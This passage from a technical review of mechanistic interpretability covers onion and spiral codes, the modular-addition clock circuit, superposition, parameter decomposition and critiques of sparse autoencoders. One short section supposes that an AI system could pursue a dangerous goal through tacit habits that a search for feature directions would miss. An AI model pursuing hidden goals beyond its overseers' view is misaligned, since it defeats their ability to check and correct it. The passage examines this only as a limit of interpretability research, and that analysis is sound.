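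The gates suggested another explanation. In a network with 1,024 dimensions, the gates shut sharply at different times, which reserved different coordinates for different positions. In a network with 64, they all closed gradually together, so each token entered the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the largest token to reach the next. To test this, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position *j*, and replaced tokens by adding

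scale(j) × (new token − old token)

The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence.

| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The onion edit also works in the largest networks, even though they store positions in separate subspaces. The researchers think it works there because the gates in every network close in order, which lets a set of scales approximate the true pattern. So a successful onion edit alone is weak evidence for an onion code, and the case for one in the small networks depends on the failure of the linear alternatives.

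Probes gave similar results. In the 64-dimensional networks, a linear probe for the whole sequence had an accuracy of 1%, and a nonlinear probe (an ordinary MLP) had 4%. A probe that repeatedly identified the dominant token and subtracted it reached 97%. A general-purpose nonlinear probe can therefore miss information that a suitable decoder recovers almost perfectly.

To test whether the subspace method fails on small networks in general, Csordás and colleagues trained 64-dimensional networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating. These networks also solved the task, but the edit for pairs of neighbours worked 95% of the time and a linear probe reached 89%. So 64 dimensions were enough for a mostly linear code, and the networks used the onion only when they could use each output to peel off a layer.

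The onion needs only 30 token directions, whereas giving each token a separate direction in every position would take 270. But its layers have to shrink quickly. If each token is stored at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one, the later tokens together add up to less than the current one, because 0.4 + 0.4² + … is about 0.67. The ninth token then has a scale of only 0.0007, so numerical precision limits the length of the sequence. The tokens also have to be read out in order, which makes the onion unsuitable as a general memory.

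### From onions to spirals

Csordás and colleagues used random tokens, but real sequences have patterns. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) examines a recurrent network, trained by another team, that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most common English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds).

The researchers found that phonemes later in a word changed the network's state less, as the onion account predicts. But the changes for one phoneme pointed in similar directions at neighbouring positions and were nearly perpendicular at distant ones, whereas the account predicts the same direction at every position.

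Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral code, in which a phoneme's contribution shrinks and also rotates by a fixed angle at each step. They compared the accounts by editing one phoneme in the network's state and checking whether the network then produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Target of the edit | Subspaces (better version) | Onion | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word | 17% | 63% | 72% |
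| Real word | 23% | 90% | 93% |

The spiral's advantage was greatest from the fourth position onwards, where shrinkage alone leaves the scales close together. The spiral formula has fewer adjustable values than the onion formula, so extra flexibility doesn't explain the advantage. Adding rotation raised accuracy from 64% to 72% in a formula with steady decay, but lowered it from 65% to 62% in the original onion formula, whose scale need not shrink steadily. These results come from one network, and networks of other sizes or designs might use a different code.

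Rotation can also make information linearly readable again. In the example with two tokens, suppose the network rotates the second token by 90° before scaling it down. The vectors for AA, AB, BA and BB become (1, 0.1), (0.9, 0), (0, 1.1) and (−0.1, 1). The coordinates now sum to 1.1 if the second token is A and 0.9 if it is B, so a linear threshold can distinguish them. A smaller rotation also works here, but leaves a narrower gap. A spiral therefore doesn't rule out linear readout. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the rotation approaches a right angle in larger networks, which would bring the spiral closer to the separate subspaces in the large GRUs.

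They also analysed recordings from electrodes in the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences. The change in response from one phoneme to the next was again smaller later in a word. They could not test for rotation with these recordings, or tell whether the brain uses these differences in size.

### Direction and length in Pythia

These experiments used recurrent networks. In transformers, one can at least ask whether the length of an activation vector matters separately from its direction. Length is nonlinear because the vectors *v* and −*v* have the same length, but a weighted sum of their components gives them opposite values.

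Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, rotated or rescaled the activation vectors in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small language model. They chose the sizes of the two changes so that both moved a vector the same distance. The vectors typically had lengths of 15 to 25.

At a distance of 1, rotation increased the model's prediction loss about 43 times as much as rescaling did. At a distance of 5, it increased the loss about 5 times as much. But rescaling did more harm on a test of subject-verb agreement. Rescaling by a distance of 5 lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation by the same distance left it at 87.9%.

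The researchers then repeated the damaged runs with some of the original intermediate results restored. Restoring the attention outputs undid 28% of the loss from rotation and 15% of the loss from rescaling. Restoring the outputs of LayerNorm, which rescales vectors before each part of a layer, undid 14% of the loss from rotation and 30% of the loss from rescaling. The researchers suggest that a vector's direction mainly guides attention, while its length carries information about a word's place in the sentence's grammatical structure.

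The evidence for that role of length is weak. Length correlated only weakly (0.14) with a word's depth in the grammatical tree. Random rescaling reduced this to 0.04, but it would weaken almost any correlation with length. The rotations and rescalings also started out matched, but by the last layer rotation had displaced the vectors about three times as far as rescaling had.

The pattern doesn't hold in all transformers either. The larger Pythia-1.4B showed a similar pattern, but in OPT-1.3B restoring attention helped more after rescaling than after rotation. In TinyLlama, which uses a different kind of normalisation, small changes in length increased the loss about five times as much as rotations did.

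An onion code depends on the relative sizes of a vector's parts, which stay the same when the whole vector is rescaled. The Pythia experiment shows that a vector's total length can affect a transformer's output, but it doesn't test for onion codes.

### Regions with different linear maps

The code with two tokens becomes easy to read once the first token is known. Let *x* be the first coordinate of *h*. It is 1.1 or 1 if the first token is A, and 0.1 or 0 if it is B. Two ReLU neurons can distinguish these cases:

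s = (ReLU(x − 0.2) − ReLU(x − 0.9)) / 0.7

This gives s = 1 for AA and AB and s = 0 for BA and BB. Then 10(x − s) is 1 if the second token is A and 0 if it is B. Below x = 0.2 the readout is 10x, and above x = 0.9 it is 10x − 10. Each is a linear readout plus a constant, but neither works in both ranges.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, describe whole networks in this way. Each ReLU neuron divides its layer's input space along a flat boundary and is on at one side and off at the other. Together, the neurons divide the space into regions called polytopes. Within a region no neuron switches on or off, so a stack of ReLU layers acts as a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. Crossing one boundary switches one neuron, so neighbouring regions usually have similar matrices and constants.

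This view explains why the meaning of a direction can change with its strength. In a linear network, doubling an activation vector would only double its effects. But a network that computes ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 1) produces 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 2, because the second neuron switches on once x exceeds 1. Black and colleagues saw a similar effect in an image classifier. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

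They tested whether regions correspond to meaning. Activation vectors that lay close together mostly shared one meaning, and so did vectors with similar lists of active neurons. In the trained classifier, region boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. An untrained network showed no such difference.

The researchers also expected the classification of a scaled vector to change where the vector crossed many boundaries, but many changes happened when it was scaled far up, where boundaries were sparse. Boundaries were densest when it was scaled down. The researchers also found directions in GPT-2 small that seemed to keep one meaning across many regions.

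Regions describe a ReLU network exactly, which directions alone do not. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a region is not a part that one can understand separately and reuse elsewhere. Black and colleagues were unsure whether this exactness justified these drawbacks.

### What carries over to large transformers

There are good reasons to doubt that onion codes are common in large transformers. A GRU has to compress the whole sequence into one vector, whereas a transformer keeps a vector for every token and can retrieve earlier ones through attention. The larger GRUs, which had more room, also stored positions in separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues reply that large language models lack room too, because they have far more features than dimensions. But that shortage could just as well produce ordinary superposition, which is easier to read.

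Nothing in the architecture rules out onion codes, though. Normalisation preserves the relative sizes of the layers, and the example above needed only two ReLU neurons to read the second token. The lack of known cases is weak evidence against them, since most interpretability methods look for linear structure. A convincing case would need evidence like that of Csordás and colleagues for small GRUs, where linear edits failed and an edit based on a specific nonlinear code succeeded.

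Transformers routinely use another nonlinear readout. Attention heads can detect that two tokens have matching identifiers by multiplying the tokens' transformed vectors. A weighted sum of the two vectors cannot detect such matches in general.

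## Structure carried by weights and circuits

When an attention head compares two tokens, the rule for what counts as a match is in the head's weights and need not appear in any activation vector. Much of what a network does depends on rules stored this way. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, and it is sometimes much easier to understand than any of the directions it uses.

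### A clock with 113 hours

The best-studied example is modular addition. With a modulus of 113, numbers start again from zero on reaching 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task and worked out how it computes the answer. The network receives *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and outputs a score for every possible answer *c* from 0 to 112. The input represents each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it doesn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

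The trained network adds by rotating, as in the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for language models. It goes through four steps:

1. The embedding matrix converts *a* into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for *b*. It uses a handful of frequencies w = 2πk/113, where *k* is a whole number.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values together and combine the products:

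   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this is only a weighted sum.
4. The network adds up the results for all the frequencies to get the score for *c*.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For the correct answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the cosine equals 1 at every frequency.

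One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than the best wrong one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of a full turn of 113. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

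The evidence for this account is unusually complete. The matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the corresponding sine or cosine of w(a + b) explains over 90% of the variance in activity. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions in the MLP's activations, the loss fell by half. When they removed only these directions, the network did worse than guessing.

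The circuit does use linear directions, but a researcher who found one of them in isolation would see a quantity that rises and falls as a + b increases, for no obvious reason. Its role becomes clear only from the trigonometric identity that connects it to the other directions. This is a milder version of the problem with the loop counter, which made sense only as part of a program.

A network's structure can be hard to detect with an unsuitable method of analysis. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks do multiplication with a modulus by adding logarithms, and a Fourier transform suited to multiplication shows that they use only a few frequencies. Earlier analyses used a transform suited to addition, so they found that the networks used all the frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm.

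For example, modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct, since 12 is 5 more than 7. On this account, a network can reuse the clock for multiplication once it has reordered the numbers by exponent. The activations looked dense or sparse depending on which algorithm the researchers had in mind.

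### How the addition circuit formed

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got these right but failed on the other pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Knowing the final circuit, the researchers could go back and look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with only the five key frequencies in its output, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. Training had three phases:

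| Epochs | Phase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | The network learned the training pairs without using the key frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | It relied more and more on the key frequencies, but did no better on new pairs |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The memorised answers faded, and the loss on new pairs suddenly fell |

Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, is probably what causes grokking. The addition circuit works with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or some other form of regularisation did not grok.

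The circuit grew in the weights for 8,000 epochs with almost no visible effect on the network's accuracy. The right measurements could have revealed that a jump in accuracy was coming, but they required knowing which frequencies to look for, and the researchers learned that from the finished network. They had no general way to predict when the jump would happen. Different training settings can also produce different mechanisms for the same task, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

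### More functions than neurons

The addition network had 512 MLP neurons for one task, and most of them each worked on a single frequency. A language model has to perform a huge number of small computations and may not have enough neurons to use a separate one for each. The toy model of superposition showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked whether a layer can also compute more functions than it has neurons.

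Their test case takes *m* features that are either 0 or 1, with only a few active at once, and asks for the logical AND of every pair. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and so outputs 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise.

The efficient design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each feature and a bias of −1, so the neuron is active whenever at least two features in its subset are. To find out whether features 1 and 2 are both active, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

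Suppose there are twenty such neurons, and two of them also happen to be connected to feature 7.

| Active features | Correct answer for "1 and 2" | Average of the twenty neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2 and 7 | 1 | 1.1 |

The errors in the bottom two rows come from the two neurons with the accidental connection. Wider layers can make such connections rarer. In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, a layer with *d* neurons has an error roughly proportional to 1/√d, so halving the error takes about four times as many neurons. If every input feature has its own dimension, the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of the logarithm of *m*.

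Input features that are themselves in superposition add another source of error, because each neuron picks up some interference when it reads them. In the theorem for this case, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as √m (the abstract gives a higher figure, m^(2/3)), which is still far below the number of pairs. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) establishes lower bounds on the size of networks that compute this way, which limit the savings.

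Small errors can grow exponentially through a deep network, because each layer works on the inaccurate results of the one before. Hänni and colleagues therefore put a layer that reduces the errors in the features between each pair of computing layers. If real networks did something similar, small disturbances to their activations should have little effect on the output. Follow-up work found plateaus in GPT-2 small where this is the case, and Hänni and colleagues consider them weak evidence of error correction.

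The most worrying result for interpretability concerns layers with no training at all. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with *random* weights almost certainly allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND. Agreement between two facts, which no linear probe could read from the two facts alone, then becomes readable too, because it equals

1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2(x₁ AND x₂)

A researcher could train a successful probe on a layer for a combination of concepts that the network never uses. The layer makes thousands of combinations available, and only the weights that read from it determine which ones the network uses. Most of what one can read from the activations is information the network could have used but didn't.

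It is unclear whether trained networks use this design. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the same problem, whereas most connections in the random-subset design are zero. The theory also assumes that features are binary and rarely active, and its guarantees apply to very large networks.

### Facts with nothing in between

Both of these examples have intermediate results that are useful for many inputs. For instance, the angle of a + b is the same for all pairs with the same sum. Recalling memorised facts may not involve any such intermediate results. *Fact Finding* (Google DeepMind, 2023) tried to reverse engineer how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays, but could not break the lookup down into meaningful intermediate steps.

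We should expect this, because the spelling of an athlete's name doesn't reveal their sport, and people with similar names need not play the same one. A network could do the lookup in several stages, but any intermediate grouping of the names would be arbitrary. It might put a goalkeeper with a golfer just because that was a convenient way to set the weights. Each stage would contribute to the lookup without tracking a property that a person could name.

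The start and end of such a lookup can still be interpretable, because the network has to combine the parts of the name and then represent the sport in a form that later layers can use. A probe could therefore find "plays basketball" as an ordinary direction without showing how the network computed it. For some facts, there may be no better explanation of the steps in between than that training adjusted the weights until the network gave the right answers.

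### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The weights that perform a lookup contain the fact, and nothing in the activations represents it before the lookup. Smith thinks that much of the information in networks could be stored this way. His regress argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued against the idea that computation requires representation.

A representation is explicit if some working part of the system stands for the thing represented, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. Knowledge is tacit if the system simply behaves in a way that fits it. Suppose a chess player finds a legal move by consulting a mental picture of the board. The picture is explicit, but the player now has to find a legal move on the picture, which is more or less the original problem. A second picture inside the first would only postpone the problem. Eventually, some machinery has to move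 knights correctly without consulting a representation of how knights move.

Smith's other chess example is AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it ranks move A above move B because a very deep search gave better results for A. It must record that ranking somewhere, but there may be no place that contains the reason, because the reason is the whole search.

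This matters for plans to check a model's features for dangerous ones. Many animals behave in ways that spread their genes, although nothing inside them represents that goal. An AI system could likewise pursue a goal through a large collection of habits. A search for a direction that represents the goal would then find nothing, even if the goal were dangerous.

One reply is that tacit computation may still leave readable traces. Smith concedes that a decision has to show up somewhere, even if the reasons for it do not, and that some judgements about the strength of a position can be read from AlphaZero's network. The addition circuit supports the reply even better. The rule for adding exists only in the weights, and no direction represents it, but every step leaves sines and cosines in the activations. Nanda and colleagues found the rule largely by studying these traces.

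The regress argument is correct, but it leaves open how large the tacit parts are. They could be tiny steps, each with a readable result, in which case a list of directions would be incomplete but still very informative. Or they could be long stretches of computation with nothing recognisable until the end. AlphaZero is an example of the long kind, but its search is ordinary code outside the neural network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Factual lookup is probably a better guide to what happens inside a language model.

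Traces can also be misleading, as the random layer shows, so finding out which ones belong to a computation requires examining the weights.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. It splits the network's parameters into pieces that add up to the original. Take a layer with the weight matrix

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Output 1** | 3 | 1 |
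| **Output 2** | 4 | −2 |

The matrix is the sum of two simpler ones, although its four numbers show no obvious pattern. The first has rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and the second has rows (1, −1) and (3, −3). If the input is (1, 1), the second matrix contributes nothing, and if the input is (1, −1), the first contributes nothing. On data made up of these two kinds of input, each matrix is a separate mechanism, and for each input the unused matrix can be deleted without changing the output.

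One could split the same matrix in infinitely many other ways, so the method needs criteria for a good split. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three: the pieces should sum to the original parameters, the network should need as few of them as possible on any given input, and each piece should be as simple as possible.

#### The first two methods

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much every piece contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the *k* highest-scoring pieces, and training reduces the difference between this output and the original one:

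D(original output, output with the top *k* pieces)

A further penalty makes the active pieces simple. It adds up the ranks (numbers of independent rows) of their matrices:

Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_c,l)

Here P_c,l is the part of piece *c* that lies in layer *l*, and s_c(x) is 1 if the piece is active on input *x* and 0 otherwise. Without such a penalty, the whole network could count as a single piece and trivially satisfy the other two criteria.

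Every piece in APD covers all the parameters and takes as much memory as the entire network. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), therefore uses smaller pieces, each of which belongs to one weight matrix and has rank one. Each piece is the product UVᵀ of two vectors, and its output is U multiplied by the dot product of V and the input. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a piece takes 3,840 numbers to store instead of about 2.4 million. A mechanism that spans several matrices is split into several pieces, which researchers have to group afterwards.

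SPD also dropped the fixed number *k*. An auxiliary network predicts how important each piece is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. SPD then scales each piece by a random factor between its importance and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays intact and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same under this scaling.

SPD uses random factors to detect pieces that cancel out. Suppose one piece raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so both would count as unimportant in a simpler test. Deleting only one moves the score by 5, so both count as important under SPD.

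These methods have worked on toy models where researchers already knew the right answer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods can recover mechanisms that act on features in superposition, need several dimensions, or do not line up with individual neurons, heads or layers. Researchers have also used them to find the induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern) in a small transformer, but nobody had applied them to a full language model before 2026.

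#### A small language model in pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues did this with a third version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). Its main change is to search for the most damaging combination of permitted deletions instead of relying only on random ones. The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging deletions found |
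| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random deletions |
| Importance | Needing many pieces at once |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder | Any part of the original weights that the pieces leave out |

The frequency term favors separating mechanisms that happen to fit into a single piece. If a piece is fully important on *N* tokens, its penalty is about N log₂(1 + N). One piece that is fully important on eight tokens has a penalty of 25.4, while two pieces that are each fully important on four tokens have a total penalty of 18.6. Some pieces still seemed to serve two unrelated purposes, depending on whether the input pointed along V or in the opposite direction.

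The model was a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000. On average, 205 were important for any one token.

When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to VPD from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly stricter count). Transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what an MLP layer does, kept splitting their latents into narrower ones as their dictionaries grew. VPD discourages this splitting because its unimportant pieces have to be harmless when switched on. If it split one mechanism into many narrow copies, switching on the idle copies would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

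The reconstruction is less impressive. The original model had a loss of 2.71, and all the pieces without the remainder had a loss of 2.72. With only the important pieces, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Stronger attacks also break the decomposition. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging deletions and 25 after 160 steps. The researchers don't think complete robustness would be desirable, but these figures leave plenty of doubt about whether the pieces marked as unimportant are unimportant.

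When each method used its normal training objective, VPD damaged the model less than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. With the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear advantage, although it did better on tests that it had not trained on.

#### What the pieces do

The new method adds most to our understanding of attention. Researchers usually study attention heads one at a time, but the pieces this method finds can span several heads. In the second layer, for example, one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights were important on nearly every token. Together they made several heads attend to recent tokens. Deleting the query piece sharply reduced attention to those tokens, while deleting other query pieces had little effect. A search for a single "previous token head" would have found only the strongest of these heads.

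Bushnaq and colleagues also traced individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the smallest set of pieces that could produce this word and found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. The six formed two pathways. One carried the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other led from the verb "lost" to predicting a pronoun.

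But when the search for damaging deletions was allowed to vary the supposedly irrelevant pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 pieces held up better, though the probability could still fall to 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer when everything else is switched off, but in the intact model many others are needed to suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier research on circuits has the same flaw, since it usually tests a circuit by removing everything else at once.

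The matching sentence about a prince also gave a set of six pieces. These seemed less specific to one gender, and running the princess sentence with them produced "his". The researchers suggest that the model predicts male pronouns unless something contradicts them. If so, the model could produce "his" without any direction for "male", and its preference for male pronouns would be tacit.

A good test of whether one understands a model is whether one can change it predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues edited the weights by hand to alter how the model predicts emotions, which they present as a proof of concept. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, trained only the one piece whose label mentioned German exclusively, and results improved immediately. Both demonstrations are small, but they use the pieces to change the model rather than to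 explain the data the pieces came from.

In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. That is optimistic, given that the results come from a model with only 67 million parameters. Even in this model, the researchers did not try to understand all 150 pieces involved in predicting one pronoun. Their diagrams also reduce each interaction between two pieces to a single number that holds only for the sentence being analysed, which hides most of what the network's nonlinear parts do.

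The pieces are still hard to name, because the labels come largely from the texts on which each piece is active. A list of such texts can easily hide a role that has more to do with position than with meaning. For example, the automatic labels missed that two of the query pieces mostly respond to tokens near the very start of a text.

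## Telling the network's features from patterns in its data

Activations come from running data through weights, so they inherit patterns from the data that the network may never use. A list of texts that activate part of a network therefore reflects the texts as much as the network. The same problem affects any method that looks for structure in one layer's activations without checking what later layers do with them.

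Features of the activations are the units that describe the activation vectors most briefly, whereas features of the model are the units that give the simplest description of the whole computation. In a graph with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another, the right units for the model would give few edges and clearly separate modules. Sparse autoencoders, principal components and single neurons all describe one layer in isolation, so they may well give the wrong units.

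### How the two come apart

Suppose a network adds two numbers, *x* and *y*. In every example it sees, *y* equals x², so the inputs all lie on a parabola. The network doesn't use this pattern, and would add (3, 2) as well as it adds (3, 9). But an autoencoder trained on its activations could still learn latents for different stretches of the parabola, and these would look like features the network uses. Real data contain many more such patterns than a network has the capacity to use, so fully describing the activations could be harder than fully describing the network.

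Even if the network does use a curve, it may divide the curve differently from an autoencoder. The autoencoder might cover the curve with 500 latents while later layers rely on 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely on a few stretches where small differences matter. The activations alone don't show where those stretches are. Similarly, an autoencoder can give each combination of colour and shape its own latent when later layers use colour and shape separately.

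The least obvious problem comes from the way networks approximate functions. A layer of ReLU neurons can't square a number directly, but it can come close by adding up several bent lines:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

Between 0 and 3, this is exact at whole numbers and never off by more than 0.25.

| *x* | Activations of the three neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
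| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

Later layers use only the output, which is the dot product of the activations with (1, 2, 2). But no activation vector points in that direction, because the first neuron is always the most active and the first entry of (1, 2, 2) is the smallest. An autoencoder trained on these vectors would learn directions along the path they trace, and nothing in its training would push it toward (1, 2, 2).

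Here one could find the right direction by looking at the output weights. That becomes much harder if a layer with 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. Each function then occupies up to ten dimensions, which overlap with those of other functions, and perhaps only one direction per function matters later. An autoencoder would probably find many of the other directions, which are by-products. These might even look meaningful, because each is active mainly when its function is in use, but their interactions with the next layer would seem very complicated.

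### Three replies

Intervening on a direction can help show whether it is one of the network's features or only a pattern in the data. The latents for the parabola would turn out to be only a pattern, for example, if moving along the curve had no effect beyond changing the sum. But an intervention can't easily distinguish the right direction from one that is merely close to it. In the squaring example, adding the vector (3, 2, 1) to the activations raises the output by 9. For its length, this vector is 80% as effective as (1, 2, 2), so a researcher who didn't already know the right direction would probably count the test as a success.

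Researchers can also use downstream computation in their search for features. The gradient of the output with respect to the three activations is (1, 2, 2) for every input, so a method that used gradients would find the direction immediately. Some autoencoders are trained to preserve the network's final output as well as the activations. Transcoders and crosscoders use activations from more than one place, and parameter decomposition starts from the weights. These methods use more of the relevant information, but not always enough. If a layer only rotates the parabola, a crosscoder trained on both sides of the layer will still find the parabola. Dictionaries of whole coloured shapes can also stay sparser than dictionaries of parts, however many layers are included.

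The remaining reply is that a readable description can be valuable even if the network uses different units. Knowing that a network represents red squares is useful whether or not it treats red and square separately. One can also recover much of the role of "red" by examining the effects of all the latents for red objects together. This reply is reasonable if the aim is to detect a concept, but less reassuring if the aim is to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, where patterns in the data may break down. For example, a list of segments of the parabola would not help predict what the network does with (3, 2).

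Understanding the weights alone wouldn't be enough for safety, because the same weights could be harmless when they separate one pair of categories and dangerous when they separate another. Researchers also need to know what the inputs mean. The argument against studying activations in isolation is therefore a reason to add information about the computation, but activations may still be a good place to start.

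### Autoencoders on random networks

If a method reveals what a network has learned, it should give different results for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of five versions of each model.

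| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | Used the weights from before training |
| Randomised | Replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance |
| Randomised except for tokens | Did the same, but kept the trained token embeddings and output matrix |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared |

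The autoencoders kept 32 latents active per token and mostly trained on 100 million tokens of text. For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 latents and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to explain them from examples. The model then used each explanation to judge whether marked tokens activated the latent. Researchers often cite high scores on this kind of test as evidence that an autoencoder has found interpretable features.

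In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The scores distinguished the versions somewhat better in small models. Measures of reconstruction quality were often similar for the two versions. One standard measure, the share of the model's performance that remains when reconstructions replace the activations, can't be compared between them, because a random network performs terribly with or without the replacement.

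The latents of a random network can still be meaningful. Except in the control, each token always has the same starting vector, and random layers evidently preserve enough of it for an autoencoder to find latents for particular words. The explanation "active on the word *river*" is then correct and earns a high score, although the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random layers increase the sparse structure in the data or even create it.

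They did find a difference between the trained and random models that the usual scores, including average interpretability, had missed. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

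The control by Korznikov and colleagues, described earlier, instead kept the network and left the autoencoder's directions nearly random. Together, the two controls make it hard to take readable latents as evidence of learned computation without a comparison.

Geometric findings also need a comparison. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so finding that the directions for two unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular means little. Four points in such a space almost always form a tetrahedron of some kind. If the vectors for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles form one, a researcher should check whether the vectors for four arbitrary groups of words do too.

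### Dictionaries that disagree

If autoencoders recovered a network's own list of features, different autoencoders should recover the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For a pair with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only around 30% of the latents had a match in the other autoencoder.

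The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from large dictionaries into small ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the small dictionaries had been missing information. They also trained autoencoders on the directions in other autoencoders' dictionaries. A latent for Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts including "scientist" and "Germany". So a larger dictionary is more complete, but its entries are not necessarily more basic.

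Tiled curves may explain part of this disagreement. Whatever the cause, not all of the entries can be the network's own units. Agreement would not prove that they are, either, because two autoencoders could both find the same parabola in the data.

### What an intervention establishes

Researchers usually address these problems with interventions, but an intervention can create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. The best-known case involves patching, in which a researcher copies part of an activation vector from one input to another.

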